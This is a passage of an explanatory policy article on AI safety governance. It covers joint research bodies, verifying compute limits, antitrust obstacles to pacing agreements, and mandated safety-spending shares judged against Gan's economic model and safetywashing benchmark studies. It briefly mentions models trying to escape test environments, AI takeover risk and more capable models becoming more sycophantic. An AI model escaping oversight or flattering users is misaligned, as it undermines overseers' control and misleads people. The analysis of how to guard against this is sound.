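| Shared protocols and good practice | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Small if they avoid sensitive subjects | No direct risk, but states may bend standards to their own interests |
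| Shared computers and software | Possible, because they have many uses | Hard to gain unnoticed on a shared system | Depends on how closely they connect to national systems | Misuse of computers, or hidden flaws in software |
| Methods of evaluation | Mostly indirect, when developers aim for a high score | Techniques for getting a model's best performance are useful to a rival | High for cyber and weapons tests | Small for shared questions, larger for access to models |

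Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the most suitable areas for joint research. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluation more difficult, but do not advise against either. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, the software used in the network's first joint test, reveal little about either country's security. Tests for false or biased statements are also much easier to share than tests of whether a model can attack a power grid.

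The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so a topic rated safe could still turn out to be useless. This concern applies especially to protocols, because governments can agree on good practice without changing what they do.

Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-authors. Companies can often share more than hostile states can. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, was an evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder areas for governments to cooperate on.

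### How could anyone check an agreement?

Suppose two countries agree not to use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train any model. One of them declares 10,000 chips, each of which does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, and runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The training run uses about 8.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is within the limit. If the country secretly adds another 2,000 chips to the same run, the total rises to about 1.04 × 10²⁶, which exceeds it.

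Secure records from a country's declared chips would not reveal cheating on undeclared ones. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips the country had, perhaps through spot checks of shipments, which Bucknall and colleagues mention as a backup. They say secure methods for verifying how computing is used are still at an early stage. Researchers are also studying whether a developer can prove which data it used to train a model, and whether an auditor can prove that a reported test result is accurate.

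The countries could develop these tools together, because each would trust a tool more if its own engineers had helped build it. They could also publish the designs and pay outsiders to find weaknesses, which would make it harder for either side to hide a flaw.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended speeding up research on verification technology, which would let parties who distrust each other make agreements. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists verification as one of seven areas in which the US government should prepare for AI that automates AI research.

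Fist and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never became dangerous. Verification research fits this approach because a government can pay for it now and decide later whether it wants an agreement. The resulting tools could also help companies check whether competitors were really slowing down.

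The think tank also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. That may work, but a country falling behind could suspect that a limit would lock in its disadvantage, and better inspection tools wouldn't remove that suspicion.

### What competition law allows

American competition law gives AI companies considerable room to research safety together but very little to slow development together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For most joint projects, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight says in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court might treat an agreement to slow AI development this way.

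A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on price competition was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous structures. Holland & Knight suggests that developers would have a much stronger case in court if they paid for safety research together but each set its own development schedule.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust lawsuits. It requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits. If the companies register the venture with the government, anyone who successfully sues over it can recover only actual losses instead of triple damages. But the act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts what members may research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would.

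Cybersecurity is another precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said companies could usually share technical information about threats, as long as they didn't discuss matters such as prices and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI incidents, vulnerabilities and defences. Discussing release dates or spending on training would be riskier.

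European rules take a similar approach. They automatically exempt many research agreements between competitors, but only if the companies' combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The leading developers together would probably exceed that limit, so they would have to justify their project individually.

Accounts differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the American companies want. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for safety coordination, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety.

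FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading developers could use the two to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department is reportedly considering new guidance.

Most competition experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Even Miller, a lawyer who advises businesses, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that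 existing law gives companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

But guidance would not stop private lawsuits. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A company could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular project, and a judge might find a favourable answer persuasive but would not have to follow it.

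Competition law is therefore a poor excuse for not doing safety research together. But it is a serious obstacle to an agreement on pacing, and only Congress could remove that obstacle completely.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Joint bodies can speed up the AI development they are supposed to make safer. Automated alignment research carries this risk because a system that can run good safety experiments can probably run other experiments too.

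Some Resolution researchers who joined to study the theory of AI agents wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they worry automation research might leave the world less time to prepare. They expect Resolution to avoid work that improves models in general, but they did not want their arrival to count as approval of everything it does.

Resolution's answer is to check its results for possible misuse before publishing them. This works when reviewers recognise that a finding is dangerous, but less well for a general method whose uses become clear only later. Joint bodies can lower the risk from the start by choosing subjects such as verification, where progress does little to improve models.

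A CERN for AI could not avoid the problem this way, because building advanced models is part of its job. Its plan would limit who can use dangerous models, but each new model could still push competitors to move faster.

### Spies and slow committees

The more members a joint laboratory has, the more ways its research could leak. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore propose two levels of membership. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members could join only less sensitive projects. Their proposal would also let the laboratory suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission. These measures would help prevent theft, but they would also keep out the rivals whose cooperation might matter most.

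Large international projects also tend to be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, Russia, the United States and others are building in France, is nine years behind schedule. CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. If an AI laboratory took 14 years to build its main computer, the chips would be outdated by the time it opened.

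To avoid this, Petropoulos and colleagues would give programme directors wide freedom, keep management layers to a minimum and exempt the laboratory from the hiring and purchasing rules that slow other EU institutions. They cite AISI as proof that a government can recruit technical experts quickly. A private donor can move even faster. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation.

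### Who hosts it, and who controls it?

Governments that pay for a laboratory usually want some of its jobs and contracts. The European plan would put the most sensitive work in one place and spread other programmes and computing centres among several countries. Host countries might pay for their own infrastructure. This arrangement would make it easier to persuade parliaments to support the laboratory, though researchers in different cities share ideas less easily than people in the same building.

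Voting is harder to settle. CERN gives each country one vote, but Petropoulos and colleagues would partly weight votes by how much each country invests. Suppose one of five members pays 60 percent of the budget and the others pay 10 percent each. If half of the voting power is divided equally and half is divided in proportion to payments, the largest payer has 40 percent of the votes and the others have 15 percent each. Under a two-thirds rule, the other four could not pass anything without the largest payer, since together they have only 60 percent. Under CERN's equal votes, they would have 80 percent and could outvote it.

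The largest payer might insist on that veto as a condition of joining, and the others might refuse to join if it got one. The host country would also have power that no voting formula could remove, because its laws would apply to the buildings and staff. A government with the world's most capable public AI laboratory on its territory might be tempted to withhold access from its partners, as the White House reportedly did with British testers.

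## Should developers have to spend a fixed share on safety research?

No major AI law appears to make developers spend a fixed share of their money or computing power on safety research. If a law required this of every developer, none would fall behind its rivals by doing it. But a company could meet the target by relabeling existing work as safety research.

### A third of the budget or a quarter of the chips

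The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. It described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, but did not calculate how much research the problems would need.

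Their broad definition of safety research covers honesty, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, bias reduction and defences against AI-assisted attacks. A company with a large fraud detection team could plausibly count some of that team's work towards the required share.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, would set shares of computing power instead of money. Its August 2026 proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that frontier developers use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to nonprofits.

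The two proposals differ more than "a third" and "a quarter" suggest, because they are fractions of different totals. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If it applied the one-third rule to its 55 research units, safety would get about 18 and capability research about 37. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, safety would get 25, customers 70 and capability research only 5. The one-third rule mainly funds safety research, while the AI Futures Project's minimums are mainly a way to pace AI development, and the slowing comes mostly from the customer minimum.

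Either would be a big change. Gan reports that Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. The company would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third.

### Levies, chip taxes and insurance

A government could also collect the money and choose the research itself. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a society should be willing to pay. He starts from the value that people place on avoiding a risk of death, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he models, at least 1 percent of GDP is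 worth spending even if the calculation ignores future generations.

These estimates are for total spending and don't address who should pay. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to fund safety research. He describes the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down.

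A tax on chips avoids the relabelling problem, because the tax office only has to count chips and a public funder decides what the money buys. If developers bought $20 billion of chips, a 1 percent tax would raise $200 million, more than twice AISI's annual budget. However, the funded researchers would still need access to unreleased models, and a developer might cut its own safety team on the grounds that it had already paid.

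Taxing chips would also make useful computing more expensive. Bayesian Investor's blog post *compute tax* (2026) discusses the economist Brian Albrecht's objection that such a tax reduces output and prevents purchases that would benefit both buyer and seller. The blogger accepts this and defends the tax only for an emergency in which ordinary taxes already raise nearly all they can. That debate was about a tax to support people who lose their jobs to AI, but a tax for safety research would have the same drawbacks. A hospital that bought chips to read scans would pay the same rate as a company training a frontier model. A levy on frontier developers alone would be better targeted, since they create most of the risk that the research is meant to reduce.

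Compulsory insurance would leave insurers to choose which research to fund. Suppose four developers belong to a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A $40 million research project would cut expected claims by $15 million at each company. No single developer would pay for it, but the mutual would save $60 million, $20 million more than the project costs.

Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examines when insurers overcome this problem. Insurers can charge risky clients more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Trout expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since neither customers nor the threat of bankruptcy gives a company enough reason to prevent them. He therefore recommends a narrow insurance mandate for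 catastrophic risks, with coverage from a specialised insurer or mutual, and would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary.

Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. Some have funded safety research and enforced good practice, while others have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information. An AI insurer would have to price catastrophes that have never happened, and its research budget would depend on those guesses. An insurance mandate might therefore produce much less research than a levy that costs the same.

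### What current rules require

Existing rules call on developers to manage risks but let them set their own budgets. METR's (2025) comparison of the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks, risk assessment and safeguards. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* identifies core requirements shared by SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and proposes that Congress build on them, beginning with evaluations of severe risks. Neither description includes a minimum for research spending.

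Gan points out that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also sets no minimum for spending on safety research. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was voluntary too, and the company reportedly never met it.

### Who should give up the computing power?

If a government raised the safety compute share (the fraction of a developer's computing power that goes to safety research), less computing power would be left for other uses. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether customers or capability researchers should get less.

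His model begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. With the 50, 5 and 45 percent split described above, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, the developer's total computing power doubles every six months, and the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Research slows when its share of computing falls, but less than in proportion. If *x* is the percentage that goes to capability research, then

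research pace = (*x*/50)^½,

where 1 is the pace at the original split. Cutting the share from 50 to 40 percent gives the square root of 0.8, or about 89 percent of the original pace. Halving the share to 25 percent gives about 71 percent. Because total computing keeps growing, even that large cut delays the end of the period by only about four months.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, for example because staff learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing spent on safety research, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up overall learning by about a fifth.

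If the computing for safety research comes from customers' share, each new capability arrives on its original date, but people get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their service and safety researchers gain time before each more dangerous model arrives, but better models come later and the developer spends longer at each level of danger.

To compare the two, Gan sets a service budget, which limits how much value customers may lose. In the main case, they may lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months. He assumes that this value rises with the square root of the computing they get. Cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent therefore reduces the value by 11.5 percent, because the square root of 35.2/45 is about 0.885. The budget thus allows almost 10 points of computing to move to safety, raising the safety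 share from 5 to 14.8 percent.

Which source involves the smaller loss depends on what happens at the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its computing power. Customers lose a lot with each month of delay if they can use all of that power at once, but little if the freed machines are unsuited to serving them. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety, starting from the position just described. Gan measures risk and services in his own units, so only the comparison matters.

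| Who gives up the computing | Cut in risk | Services lost | Cut in risk per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed computing later | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the developer's computing after the period ends, taking computing for safety research from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below that share, capability research should give up some computing too.

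### From 75 percent to 51, or from 25 to 14

In the model's main case, moving computing from customers to safety early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. More than a third of all computing goes to safety at first, and the share falls to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. A constant share of 14.8 percent reduces what customers get by the same amount but lowers the probability only to 58 percent.

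The 75 percent is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent, and if it is 10 percent, the policy lowers it to about 5 percent.

Gan adds up the risk over time into a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). The policy cuts *H* by about half whether the initial probability is 75 percent or 25 percent. In the first case, *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71, which lowers the probability to 51 percent. In the second, *H* falls from 0.29 to 0.15, which lowers the probability to 14 percent. The model therefore doesn't help determine whether the initial probability is 75 percent or 5 percent.

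The size of the cut depends largely on another assumption, the productivity of safety research. Gan fitted it so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, would lower the probability from 75 percent to 40. The AI Futures Project had given 40 percent for a different policy, a system of risk assessments. Gan treated that figure as the effect of a pause, which makes safety research very productive in the model. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, the best policy of this kind would lower it to 58 percent instead of 51.

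In a harsher test, the underlying danger is the same but safety research is a quarter as productive. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is then 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it to 97 percent. A spending rule can improve safety only if the research it funds can produce discoveries.

The answer to whether customers or capability research should give up computing for safety research is just as sensitive. In the model, customers can never get more than 95 percent of the computing, because safety research always keeps at least 5 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, capability research is therefore always the cheaper source.

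| Change to the main case | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much computing customers can use later |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Pace depends less on computing (power of 0.3 instead of one half) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Pace falls in full proportion to computing (power of 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
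| Extra computing is worth less to customers (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of the value of their services | 106.5% | Capability research |

The first of these changes may apply to Anthropic, whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. That is above the 64 percent research share at which Gan's answer switches, and he concludes that extra safety computing there should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes serving free users and internal work, so the research share could be lower. OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research in 2025, close to Gan's starting assumption.

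Gan's case for spending early depends partly on his assumption that safety research is equally productive throughout the period. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when much smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's model, letting safety's share grow relative to customers' could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. He separately tests a threefold rise, which falls just short on its own, but developers who expect AI to do most of their alignment research may be counting on a larger one.

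### How to pass without changing anything

Gan assumes that a regulator can see what each experiment is for and enforce the split between safety and other research, but a real regulator would have to rely on the experiments' labels.

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing for research and labels 60 of them safety research. A new law requires it to spend a third, or about 333 units, on safety research. The company could move 273 units to new safety experiments. It could also find 273 units of existing work on following instructions, factual accuracy and model testing that have something to do with safety, and relabel them as safety research. Or it could shrink the total by reclassifying some capability research as product development. If it declared only 180 units of research, its original 60 would be a third.

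People can do this honestly, because more accurate models really are safer in some ways. Earlier counts of safety papers had the same difficulty with human feedback training. A regulator would need evidence that the work improved safety by more than ordinary progress would have.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, provide that evidence. They combined the results of a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

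| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
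| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A company could therefore raise its scores on the first four benchmarks by building a bigger model, without doing any safety research. As a real example of a misleading measure, Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's use of part of a bias test to measure safety, although results on that part had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

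The last two rows are more useful to a regulator. More capable models flattered users more, so ordinary progress was making that problem worse. Research on it is therefore less likely to be capability research labeled as safety research. But a low or negative correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that the benchmark is good.

Later research has complicated these findings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 newer models on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model has to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. When the researchers averaged each model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, the scores had a 71 percent correlation with scores on a general knowledge test. When they counted only how often the model recognised safe records, the correlation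 was 16 percent. A company that can choose the scoring method can therefore influence whether its benchmark appears to track capability.

R-Judge's official score was also easy to game. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. The three benchmarks that most of the models completed ranked the same 18 models differently. This is reasonable, since they test different behaviour, but it means no single score could show whether a developer's safety budget had worked.

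*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, is more encouraging. It finds that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerabilities much more than general progress would have. A spending rule should pay for such training. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect disagreement about the measurements, which is that safety tests, unlike capability tests, depend partly on a judgement about harm. GPT-5 writes far better than GPT-2, but someone could still judge it more dangerous because it has enough knowledge to help with a weapon.

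### Publish it or it doesn't count

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these arguments by requiring developers to publish the work. An auditor would check that the code and results from the required share of computing were public, without deciding whether each experiment was about safety. A company that used that share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

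Requiring developers to publish their safety experiments is the cleverest answer to relabelling so far. But developers would hesitate to use their best models and methods in those experiments, so they might learn less about the systems that matter most. The project would therefore allow exceptions for details such as a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more, though companies could use any of these exceptions to hide capability work.

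Even honest safety research can speed up capability. Both Gan and the AI Futures Project consider a case in which five units of computing used for safety research advance capability as much as one unit used for capability research. With the 25 percent safety minimum, capability research would have the equivalent of 10 percent of computing instead of 5. By Gan's square-root formula, capability research would still slow to about 45 percent of its original pace.

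For a regulator, whether safety research also advances capability matters more than uncertainty about how productive the research is. Gan tested fixed shares that a regulator might choose before knowing how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capability, the best fixed share was at most 0.28 percentage points worse than one chosen with full knowledge. When it did, the gap was as large as 5.9 points at the main service budget. Auditors would therefore learn more from checking how the published research affects capability than from estimating its value for safety.

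### Spending rules or rules on outcomes

An outcome rule specifies how safe a developer must be and lets the developer decide how to get there. Bengio and colleagues support both this approach and the one-third share. They want developers to show through safety cases that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and to be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposes minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks, with independent checks that companies meet them. These outcome rules don't require anyone to define safety research.

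The main argument for outcome rules is that a company's safety spending is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A third of the budget may be far too little for a company whose models have tried to escape their test environment, and wasteful for one whose models are too weak to do much harm. A risk limit also gives a developer a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model, pay for better monitoring or choose a safer design, which a spending rule does not. Under a spending rule, a company that finds a cheap solution has to keep spending anyway.

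For these reasons, the AI Futures Project would ideally replace its own compute shares with a limit on risk. Independent assessors with employee-like access would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1 percent a month. Even under that limit, if three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 17 months, the chance of avoiding a takeover would be only about 60 percent (0.99 to the power of 51). The project accepts the 40 percent risk in its example only because it estimates a 75 percent risk if development proceeds at full speed.

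The problem with outcome rules is that nobody can measure a 1 percent monthly chance of something that has never happened, so the limit would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press them for higher ones to punish a company it disliked. Ordinary tests can't replace this judgement, because they can't rule out a dangerous ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' published capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one.

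A spending rule is easier to check than an outcome rule because an auditor can count chips and hours. The same percentage also applies to every frontier developer, which makes favouritism easier to spot. A spending rule also supports research that companies may neglect under an outcome rule. A company that has to keep this month's risk low will buy monitoring and security before it funds a theory of alignment that might be useful in five years. It has even less reason to fund such a theory because others would share the benefits.

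Gan's model can't settle the choice, because he compares ways of dividing computing power but doesn't test them against a limit on risk. It does weaken the argument for a permanent fixed share, since a share that changed over time gave more protection and left customers no worse off. Bengio and colleagues suggest similar flexibility for regulation in general, with requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

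On balance, outcome rules are the better basis for deciding whether a developer may train or release a dangerous model. A one-third spending rule would be premature while most developers have not published even a rough estimate of their current share. A small minimum would be reasonable to add, mainly to fund long-term research. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability research, and would raise the share towards 25 percent only if the published work seemed to be improving safety.
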